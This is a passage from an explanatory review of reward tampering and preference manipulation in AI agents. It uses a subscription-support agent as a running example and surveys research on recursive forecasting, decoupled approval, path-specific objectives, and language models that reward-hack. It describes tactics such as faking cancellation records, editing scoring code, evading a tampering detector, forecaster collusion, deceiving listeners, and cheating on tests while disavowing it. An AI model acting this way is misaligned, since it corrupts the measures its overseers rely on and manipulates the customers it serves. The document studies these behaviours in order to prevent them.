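Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner gets the benefit. In the small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting. In the simulated recommender with population-based training, it had no noticeable effect on how much users changed. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that simulation because the copies came to have different users and so needed different predictions.

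The support company would create a similar outer loop if it gave each of 20 predictors its own customers and regularly copied the most accurate predictors. A predictor whose forecasts had driven away its least predictable customers would score well. With yearly renewals, the company could select only once a year, so selection would act slowly. Faster feedback on the forecasts would speed it up.

### Recursive forecasting

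In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes a way to get such feedback. The proposal concerns models that aim only for reward they will receive soon after answering. A developer can reward such a model's one-month forecasts for accuracy, but if it can't wait for longer forecasts to resolve, it has to reward them for how convincing they look. The model may then focus on sounding convincing, even if it could have forecast accurately.

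Arun would replace one long forecast with a chain of short ones. For a renewal, the steps might be:

1. On day 7, the model predicts the forecast it will give on day 90.
2. On day 90, it predicts its forecast for day 180, and the difference between the day-7 and day-90 answers determines the day-7 reward.
3. On day 180, it predicts its forecast for day 270, and the day-90 answer gets its reward.
4. On day 270, it predicts whether the customer will renew, and the day-180 answer gets its reward.
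5. On day 365, the company scores the day-270 forecast against the actual renewal.

The model is now rewarded for its day-7 forecast after 83 days instead of 358. The last forecast, on day 270, is scored against the real result, so the best one is the true probability. The best day-180 forecast is then the average of the true probabilities the model might report on day 270, and so on back to day 7. If half of a group of similar customers will have an 80% forecast on day 90 and the other half 40%, the best forecast for each of them on day 7 is 60%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *higher order forecasts* described a similar chain for human forecasters, who have little incentive to work on questions that resolve in 2050.

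The method closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard form of the bootstrapping that critics use:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward now + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

The renewal chain has no reward before the end and no discounting, so γ is 1 and each estimate moves towards the next. If the day-7 forecast is 60%, the day-90 forecast is 70% and the learning rate α is 0.1, the update moves the day-7 forecast to 61%. The main difference is that temporal-difference learning is meant to teach a critic to predict, whereas Arun hopes that a model that can already forecast well will do so once it knows how its reward works.

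Errors can build up along the chain, as they do for critics. If the model adds two points of optimism at each of the four forecasts, the first will be eight points too high. Arun expects training to correct this because each biased forecast differs from the next one, which lowers its reward. This is an argument about incentives, and the proposal reports no experiments.

The method also requires the model to believe that the developer will carry out the later steps. The developer must keep control of the rewards until the end and be able to measure the final result reliably. The forecast must also have little effect on the result. Arun imagines AI companies asking a shared forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company believes the forecast and speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast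 come true.

### Training an agent on recursive forecasts

The support company would want to use these forecasts to reward its agent, but Arun specifically warns against this. A policy trained against forecasts of a long-term measurement could learn to tamper competently with the measurement. This can happen even if the forecaster is accurate and honest about what the measurement will show.

Suppose the agent closes a cancellation request as a duplicate, so the customer is likely to be billed for another year. A predictor that accurately models the billing system will correctly raise its forecast of a recorded renewal, perhaps from 30% to 95%. The agent gets the higher reward as soon as the forecast arrives, months before the renewal date. A weaker predictor might not raise its forecast, and an agent that had to wait for the renewal to be rewarded would learn the tactic much more slowly.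 Better forecasts make tampering easier to learn, along with everything else that raises recorded renewals.

The forecaster could also collude with its own later instances. Suppose a customer with a day-7 forecast of 60% announces in March that they are definitely leaving. Honest forecasts drop to 0% on day 90 and stay there, so the day-7 forecast has a squared error of 0.36 and the others have none. If the later instances instead report 40%, 20% and 0%, each of the three steps has a squared error of 0.04, for a total of 0.12. The forecaster would earn more total reward for giving the company less accurate forecasts.

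A model that aims for the combined reward of all its instances might collude, but one that aims only for the reward on its current answer would not, because the day-90 instance would lose reward by helping the day-7 instance. Arun is unsure how serious collusion would be, since it is hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly. Collusion would be easier if the forecasts had a lot of influence, for example if they were used to decide which customers got help. The instances could then agree on a low forecast, and the resulting lack of help would make it accurate.

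### Predictors used only in training

Suppose the company uses the forecasts only as training rewards. If it fits the predictor once, to old records, the predictor can't influence its own labels, because those customers have already renewed or left. The forecasters that Ye and colleagues trained couldn't influence theirs either, because the questions had already been resolved. Han and colleagues used questions that were still open, but their agent only searched for information and stated a probability, which is unlikely to have changed the outcomes.

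The predictor can influence its own training labels once the company retrains it on newer customers. Its forecasts affect the agent's training, the agent's later replies affect renewals, and those renewals become the new labels. A forecast comes after the conversation it rewards, so it affects that customer only if they contact the updated agent again. It mostly influences other customers, whose renewals the predictor will forecast later.

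The incentive has the same form as in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where a learner could accept a small loss now for an easier task later. For example, a predictor might give high forecasts to replies that drive away undecided customers. Those forecasts would be wrong at first, but if the agent learned to reduce such customers' chance of renewing from 50% to 10%, the expected penalty for forecasting the true probability would fall from 0.25 to 0.09. Ordinary gradient training does not reward the predictor for that later gain, but selecting predictors by their later accuracy could. The company can reduce this risk by testing all candidate predictors on the same customers, so that if one predictor makes those customers easier to forecast, the other candidates' scores improve too.

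Using the forecasts only for training also takes some discipline, because an accurate renewal forecast is useful to other people in the company. If account managers use it to decide whom to call, a customer's forecast affects whether that customer renews, and the predictor has the direct influence that Oesterheld and colleagues analysed.

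## When do these behaviours count as reward tampering?

A support agent could raise the recorded renewal rate by offering everyone a half-price renewal or by closing cancellation requests as duplicates. Neither is what the company wants, and researchers call both *reward hacking*. Only the second is reward tampering, because it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Africa and Ting (2025) explain in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that most reward hacking requires a reward that better describes the task. Tampering, which they call wireheading, requires a system in which the agent can't control the measurement, because a better description doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the score.

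### Intended and implemented rewards

The standard account comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The *intended* reward function would reward exactly the task the developer has in mind. The *implemented* one is usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. If *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, Θ* stands for the settings of the intended function and Θₜ for those of the implemented function at that time, then:

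intended reward = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ*)

observed reward = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

Training raises the observed reward. If the agent's actions can change Θₜ, changing it may pay better than doing the task.

In the paper's gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a tiled floor, and the user wants only diamonds in the goal area. The reward is

*θ*(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + *θ*(rock) × rocks in the goal area

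The correct reward settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip a setting between +1 and −1 by walking over the tile that holds it. A standard agent does best by making both settings +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the observed reward is 3 per step and the intended reward is −1.

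Flipping a setting is *function tampering*. Walking around the user to avoid a correction is *feedback tampering*, which means influencing the information that trains or updates the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of function tampering.

*Input tampering* leaves the function alone and gives it false information. In another version of the gridworld, the reward program sees only a few tiles near the agent, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It can then earn a high reward in the goal area without moving a diamond. (Farquhar and colleagues also use a gridworld with a camera to test MONA.)

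### Sorting the support agent's behaviours

Several behaviours from earlier sections are easy to place:

| What the agent does | Kind |
|---|---|
| Edits the script that calculates the renewal rate | Function tampering |
| Asks unhappy customers to hold complaints until the second week | Input tampering with the forecast |
| Closes a cancellation request as a duplicate | Input tampering with the renewal record |
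| Offers everyone a half-price renewal | Reward hacking without tampering |
| Drives out customers who are unlikely to renew | Reward hacking without tampering |

Changing how the company counts renewals can be either function or input tampering. The agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the rule to count free trials as renewals, and with the input if it marks particular customers as test accounts so that the unchanged rule skips them. If it drives customers out instead, the rule is unchanged and the records are accurate, and the problem is the company's choice of rule.

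The false promise is harder to classify, but it looks like input tampering. The customer really is satisfied in the first week, and the rating reports this correctly, so one could instead say that the predictor simply overrates satisfied customers. But the company uses the rating as a sign that the agent solved the problem. Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relationship between an input and the thing it is meant to reflect by how the input would respond if that thing changed. Customers whose problems remain unsolved give an honest agent lower ratings, but after a false promise the rating is high whether or not the problem is solved. In a similar case, Everitt and colleagues consider social media algorithms to be already tampering with their reward process if the algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes and their intended task is to serve useful content.

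Login reminders are a less clear-cut case. With reminders, customers who find the product useful still log in more than others, but everyone logs in more often than before. Whether this is tampering depends on how much variation the company considered normal when it chose logins as an input. The definition requires this judgement because it depends on conditions the developer assumed would hold, which aren't part of a description of the agent's environment. A company that wants to test for tampering should therefore write these conditions down before training.

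Whether obstructing cancellations counts as reward tampering depends on what a "renewed" entry is supposed to mean. If it means the customer paid, the entry is true and the company has chosen a poor target. If it means the customer chose to stay, obstruction makes the entry false. The second reading fits the company's objective better, so obstruction is best treated as input tampering.

Those false entries also become training labels when the company refits its predictor, which makes them feedback tampering too. But the agent may have no incentive to corrupt the labels. If the company rewards a January conversation with a day-seven forecast, the update is finished long before the next predictor is trained on that customer's data. A more lenient predictor next year can't raise January's reward, so the corruption is a side effect. The agent does have an incentive if later forecasts also count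 towards the earlier update, or if the company selects among agents by their later scores.

An auditor may prefer a definition that ignores incentives. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, classify a change to an agent's software by comparing the code before and after it. The category depends on which function the change affects and which obligation it breaks, such as keeping records accurate, regardless of what the model intended or whether its score rose.

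### Scoring the future with today's reward function

An agent that plans ahead can score its predicted future with the reward function it has now. At time *k* it maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) over future times *t*, instead of the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ). This is *current-reward-function optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent no longer has a direct incentive to rewrite the function, because the old function scores the states that follow.

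If an agent's reward function changes, its later actions will follow the new one. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current function, so that its later actions serve the same goal. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that instead plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

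The result for this second agent requires the reward function to score only the state of the world, not its own settings. It also requires the function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. The support company breaks that condition if account managers use the predictor to decide whom to call.

GRPO doesn't plan like this, but the company can use the same idea. It can save a copy of the scoring code on the day of the conversation, keep it out of the agent's reach, and run it on the customer's record a year later. The copy has to stay secure for the whole year, and if it contains a mistake, the company must either accept the mistake for every conversation still awaiting a result or correct it and give up the protection. The copy still reads the billing database, so closing a cancellation request as a duplicate earns the agent as much reward as before.

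Everitt and colleagues discuss protecting the reward's inputs by computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens can still believe that no diamond is there. The reward program must read those beliefs correctly, or the agent can learn beliefs that the program misreads. Language models may have beliefs that could be used this way, since Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant seems to have kept most of its product knowledge after it stopped reporting it. For renewals, however, the agent's belief in January about whether a customer will renew in December is still a forecast.

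### Learning a reward that the agent can't influence

Another approach treats the intended reward function as something the agent has to learn. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can't change which function it should expect to infer. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this.

In *direct learning*, the agent assigns a probability to each candidate for the intended reward function and updates these probabilities based on what users do and say. It tries to maximise the intended reward, so misleading feedback is useless to it. If it pressures a customer into a five-star rating, it should recognise that the rating is weak evidence of what the customer wants. This requires a correct model of how feedback depends on the intended reward function and the agent's behaviour. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended reward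 function and so can't learn the model from experience. The protection fails if the model treats coerced ratings as sincere.

The *counterfactual* approach avoids this requirement. The agent predicts which reward function it would have ended up with under a fixed, safe policy, then maximises that function. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. This assumes that the agent can learn how users update the function, and that they would update it the same way under the safe policy. Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, possibly by unwelcome means such as interrogating the user.

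The support company could build a rough version by letting a fixed, older agent serve a random group of customers and training the predictor only on their renewals. The agent in training never talks to those customers, so it can't corrupt their labels. But the predictor is never trained on how customers respond to the new agent's behaviour, and may keep overrating false promises for as long as the company uses it. The labels would also still arrive a year late.

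Uninfluenceable learning is better suited to finding out what the company values than to measuring outcomes. The agent is supposed to influence whether customers renew, so making renewals independent of the agent would remove the reason for rewarding them.

### Approving one action while carrying out another

*Decoupled approval* tries to make tampering unprofitable even when the agent can corrupt its feedback. In Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, each training step works as follows:

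1. The policy draws an action and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, the *query*, from the same policy.
3. A supervisor scores how good the query would be in that situation.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the score, and the action carried out gets no credit.

Suppose an honest reply deserves an approval score of 0.6. A tampering reply deserves 0.2 but also alters the scoring tool, adding 0.5 to whatever score comes next. In ordinary training, the tampering reply receives 0.7, so training favours it. Under decoupled approval, suppose the policy picks each reply half the time. The extra 0.5 is then added equally often to queries about either reply, so their average scores are 0.85 for honesty and 0.45 for tampering. The difference is 0.4, the same as without tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove that the corruption cancels out of the average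 update whenever it adds the same amount regardless of the query.

Uesato and colleagues accept that this condition often fails in practice. For example, a reply might persuade the supervisor that replies like it are good, which raises the score only for queries about that reply. With the same numbers, and a policy that tampers with probability *p*, the tampering query now averages 0.2 + 0.5*p*, which is higher than the honest query's average only when *p* exceeds 0.8. Decoupling can therefore still discourage such a reply while it is rare, and they suspect that this holds more generally.

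They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
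| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because agents trained with it consider only the current step and don't seek out blocks to move. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector caught all tampering by an agent it hadn't trained on, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and evaded it in 46% of episodes.

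The supervisor in this experiment was a network already trained on the true rewards, so its approval took long-term consequences into account. The support company has no such supervisor, because it doesn't know in January which reply will lead to a renewal in December. It also can't replace the approval with observed renewals, because the query is a reply that no customer received. Decoupled approval therefore can't use a late result as the reward, though it can protect a judgement made now from tampering.

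### What language models have done

Denison and colleagues gave an early demonstration of reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming tasks, beginning with flattery, then put it in a setting where it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of trials, though it had not been trained to do so.

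Tampering is far more common when it is easy and training rewards it. Africa and Ting trained two small models whose reward was the grade they gave their own work. On a summarization task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a version rewarded by an external measure. The model overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when its grades did not affect the reward and by about 0.92 when they determined it, so control over the reward added to existing overconfidence.

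Stronger models cheat even when they are not so directly invited to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task setup, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimated length of task the model can complete ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators treat the cheating. In some cases the model extracted hidden solutions, which gives it the answers but leaves the scoring process intact.

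*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts these behaviours separately. Across 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, between 0 and 13.9% of runs contained an exploit. The most common exploits were skipping or faking required steps (31%) and using leaked information (24%), so tampering with the evaluation made up a minority of them. Exploits rose sharply when tasks were chained five steps long, which Thaman attributes to the fifth step being the first whose result the model can't check. An agent working towards next year's renewals can't check its result either, but the benchmark's few minutes of simulated work are weak evidence about that case.

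The highest reported rates of tampering come from agents that rewrite their own software and keep the versions that score best. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit the published records of five such systems, and it found tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations. In two systems with long runs, changes from the first ten iterations were still in the final best agent 80 to 100 iterations later. The rates probably include many false alarms. In tests with planted examples, the auditor caught about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would flag at least one of them 48% of the time. However, the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so the auditor may wrongly flag ordinary ones less often.

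Training can also make a model do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Copies were trained on invented documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each prefer. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, a late version broke a promise of honesty in order to finish in 87% of runs. When they described a grader that rewards honesty, it did so in 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Doing what the grader rewards isn't tampering, but a model that puts this above its developers' wishes might tamper if it expected a higher reward.

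Simple defences work well in these tests. When Thaman restricted file access and protected the scoring process, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and models solved the task almost as often as before. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents edited the evaluation code in half of their runs, but none of these edits succeeded when an untouched external copy of the code was used for scoring. That study used weak models and counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some of the edits may have been mistakes.

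Benchmark designers can lock the scoring code because the agent doesn't need to change it. But a support agent has to change customer accounts, and the permission that lets it correct a real duplicate also lets it close a valid cancellation request. The company could have a person or a separate system confirm each change to a cancellation record, and keep those confirmations until the renewal date. However, *BenchShield* (2026) points out that an agent can respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success. The half-price offer would pass these checks because the agent is allowed to offer discounts and the customers really do renew.

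## Can an agent be rewarded for good results without being rewarded for changing people?

Customers choose whether to renew, so the support agent can mostly affect renewals only by affecting what customers think. Suppose three customers who planned to leave all renew. The agent fixed a broken import for one of them. It showed another a feature she needed and hadn't noticed. It spent months telling the third that switching software usually goes badly, until he no longer wanted to try. Each renewal earns a reward of 1, and protecting the billing database doesn't help, because it records all three renewals correctly. In a causal diagram, all three cases follow the same path, from the conversation to the customer's attitude and then to the renewal. The control incentive that makes the agent useful therefore also gives it a reason to change what customers want.

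### Recommenders that change their audience

Much of the research on this problem concerns recommender systems, which can earn more clicks by changing what people like. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this *user tampering*. Under its definition, a system tampers with users if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations didn't affect opinions. A developer with a simulator can test for this by switching off the effect on opinions, retraining the system and comparing the two policies.

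Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

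The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session working out a user's politics. In the next quarter it mostly showed articles the user disagreed with, and after that mostly articles from the user's own side. Showing the opposing articles lost clicks at first but gained more later. If eight of them raised a left-wing user's click rate from 40% to the limit, the recommender would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks while showing them and gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 on the next 15 left-wing articles. It treated right-wing users in the same way but didn't try to polarise centrists.

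A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. Tampering therefore gained the recommender little, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so their result shows what a learner does with such an opportunity but not how often one arises with real audiences.

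They also find a weakness in Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward the clicks predicted for a user the recommender has not influenced. If the user later becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it will keep recommending content that suits their old interests.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had not changed the customer

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its users should hold. A *path-specific objective* leaves the delicate part out of the agent's calculation:

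path-specific reward = the reward if the action had all its other effects, but the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action

In the paper's toy example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific reward scores the short path as if the person were still blocking it. The short path then earns 0, so the agent takes the long one.

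For the support agent, the delicate part might be a customer's fear of switching to a rival. With some invented renewal rates, the rewards would be:

| Reply | Problem solved? | Customer afraid to switch? | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reply | No | No | 40% | 40% |
| Frightens the customer | No | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Fixes the problem | Yes | No | 80% | 80% |
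| Fixes the problem and frightens the customer | Yes | Yes | 90% | 80% |

Under the ordinary reward, the agent does best by fixing the problem and frightening the customer. Under the path-specific reward, frightening the customer neither raises nor lowers its reward. If these four replies formed a GRPO group, both fixes would have an advantage of +20 points, so training would reinforce the frightening fix as strongly as the plain one. Frightening replies could still become more common as a side effect if they happened to contain good solutions.

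Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate. Path-specific rewards slowed the change in those interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the interests still drifted, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests.

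### What the company would need to know

In practice, fixing a problem would also affect the customer's feelings, though the table assumes it doesn't. The company would then need the renewal rate of customers whose problem the agent solved but who feel as they would have felt if it hadn't, and no such customers exist. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify an effect of this kind. A developer can calculate it with a simulator or by making further causal assumptions.

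The company must also estimate how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how people usually change, or freezing the delicate part at its starting value. Freezing a customer's feelings in January would assume that they barely change in a year. A trusted policy could be last year's agent, but if that agent frightened people, the company would treat their fear as natural.

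The company also has to choose what to call delicate. If it includes the customer's whole attitude, every reply earns the same reward, because service can affect renewal only through that attitude. If it includes only the fear of switching, the agent can still gain by making customers dependent on it. A workable list would probably include fears, habits and wishes but leave out accurate beliefs about the product, so that the agent gets credit when a customer learns that the import now works. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice as a complicated ethical decision.

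### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also compare users with the people they would otherwise have been, but add that comparison to the ordinary reward. They train a model on users' past choices to infer their preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then score the items that users choose in three ways:

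objective = value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under "natural" preferences

The natural preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. An item that appeals to the user only because the system changed their preferences scores well on the first term and badly on the others. The constants ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

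The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Value of chosen items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pleased its users most, but with items that their original selves would have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented this but reduced current engagement by about 30%. The total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is weak evidence of success because the penalised recommender was trained on that total.

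A real company can't observe preferences, so the researchers repeated the test using only their learned model of users. The penalised recommender again scored far higher on the true preferences (15.52 against 3.36). The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than double its true score. Like other learned predictors, it overestimated a policy trained against it. The simulation made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, to give the recommender a reason to manipulate users. Each history covered only ten choices.

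For a support agent, it isn't obvious what should replace the random recommender. Random replies would be nonsense, and if silence were used instead, almost any help would count as interference.

### Which self should judge the result?

These methods assume that the right judge is the person a customer would have become without the agent. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any version of a person is the right judge. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning so that each action can change both the state of the world, *s*, and how the person judges it, θ. The same event then has a different reward *R*_θ for each θ, and the designer has to choose which θ to use.

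In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each one at +100. Three exposures are therefore worth −300 to the original Bob and +300 to the final Bob. If Bob rates each exposure when it happens, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximises his satisfaction over time will convert him.

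Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Lets the agent shape its own judge |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old wishes |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
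| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not change how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The version the designer considers right | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the agent could bring about, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

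An agent can't change what a person wanted at the start, but it can still harm that person if it is rewarded for satisfying those initial wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although living as one would make him miserable. An agent that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

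The support company's yearly renewal is most like the final reward, because it depends only on what the customer wants in December. The agent could therefore be rewarded for changing what the customer wants by then. Hindsight feedback has the same weakness when the agent has had time to make such a change.

Shortening the period that counts towards the reward doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow methods of influence and leaves less time for a change in someone to increase the reward. But it also hides delayed harms, which is why clickbait works well for a recommender with a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a person has two possible selves and can change from one to the other but not back. They prove that, under real-time reward, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal whenever the changed self yields a higher average reward in the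 long run.

The examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail in some case, not that every agent trained on one will behave badly. But they assume perfect knowledge of what each self wants, so measuring preferences better would not solve the problem. The mathematics also can't determine whether an influence is good. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who dislikes exercise until a coach gets them into the habit, and many people would approve of that coach.

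### Influence that people want

Carroll and colleagues point out that for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, changing people may be the main purpose. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. They would let an AI system pursue a person's estimated well-being only within limits. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, caps how much the person may regret the whole course of events.

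The self who looks back is again the final one, whom the system has had the longest time to shape, so after his conversion Bob would endorse it. Kanwal and Tran's other limits are meant to catch such cases, but their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and the company would still have to decide how much regret or inner conflict to allow.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking users beforehand how they want to be helped. Providers would offer an optional mode that serves long-term well-being, in which the user chooses between a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks along and a *coach* that challenges them. The assistant must justify any pushback, and the user can overrule it. A support customer could ask the agent to teach them to build reports instead of building the reports for them. The customer would be agreeing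 to a kind of influence they can foresee, not to months of discouraging remarks about competitors. But Anderson and colleagues also want to measure success by outcomes such as reduced regret, and an agent could reduce regret by lowering what people hope for.

The method of influence may separate acceptable from unacceptable influence more clearly than the result does. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) make this kind of distinction for language models, whose answers should respond to genuine evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige. Their technique adjusts a model's own reports and doesn't protect users, but the company could apply the same standard to how its agent influences customers. Secrecy can also make well-intentioned influence manipulative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how dialogue changes people's beliefs, classes covert steering as manipulative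 even when the hidden aim is to encourage healthy coping.

### Tests with language models

Beliefs are easier to protect than preferences, because a developer can compare them with the facts. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with *belief misalignment*, the distance between what a listener believes after a message and what is true. An earlier measure counted only how far the listener's beliefs moved. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance of one. An honest seller moves that belief to 0%, a change of 50 points. A misleading seller moves it to 90%, a change of 40 points, so the earlier measure penalises the honest seller more. Belief misalignment is 0 points for the honest seller and 90 for the misleading one.

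In simulated conversations, eight models deceived their listener in about 26% of turns, even when their instructions looked harmless. Training that penalized deception over whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. This shows that a developer can discourage one harmful way of getting a good result while the model still has a task to complete. But the listeners were language models that trusted the speaker, and the judge had every relevant fact about the house being discussed. A support company could check claims about its product this way, but it has no similar set of facts about what a customer ought to want.

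Even asking people what they want can influence their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found experimentally that teaching people a particular way of comparing outcomes shifted the preferences they then reported on the same kind of task. A company that surveyed its customers to establish their "natural" preferences would still have to choose how to ask, and that choice could affect the results.

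Ordinary assistants can also shift people's priorities without being told to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 US adults in which talking a decision over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini moved participants' values towards personal concerns, compared with non-interactive AI help, even though the prompt did not mention values. The shift had receded by the next task, so the study is not evidence of lasting change. But if the support agent talks to a customer on the day they decide whether to renew, it needs to influence them for only a few minutes, and a survey the following week might find no change.

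## Is it safer to reward approval, forecasts or observed results?

Researchers disagree about when to judge an agent's work. Some want to wait until its consequences are observed, because a judge who hasn't seen them may be mistaken or deceived. Others want to judge the work before then, because an agent rewarded for consequences may produce them in ways that nobody would have agreed to.

### The case for real consequences

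In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for waiting to see an action's effects before rewarding it. They use the term *prejudgement* for a score that a person gives an action without seeing its effects, and call a reward *grounded* if it comes from those effects. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. By this definition, a renewal is a grounded reward and an overseer's approval is not. The day-seven forecast falls in between, because it uses real reactions to predict a later one.

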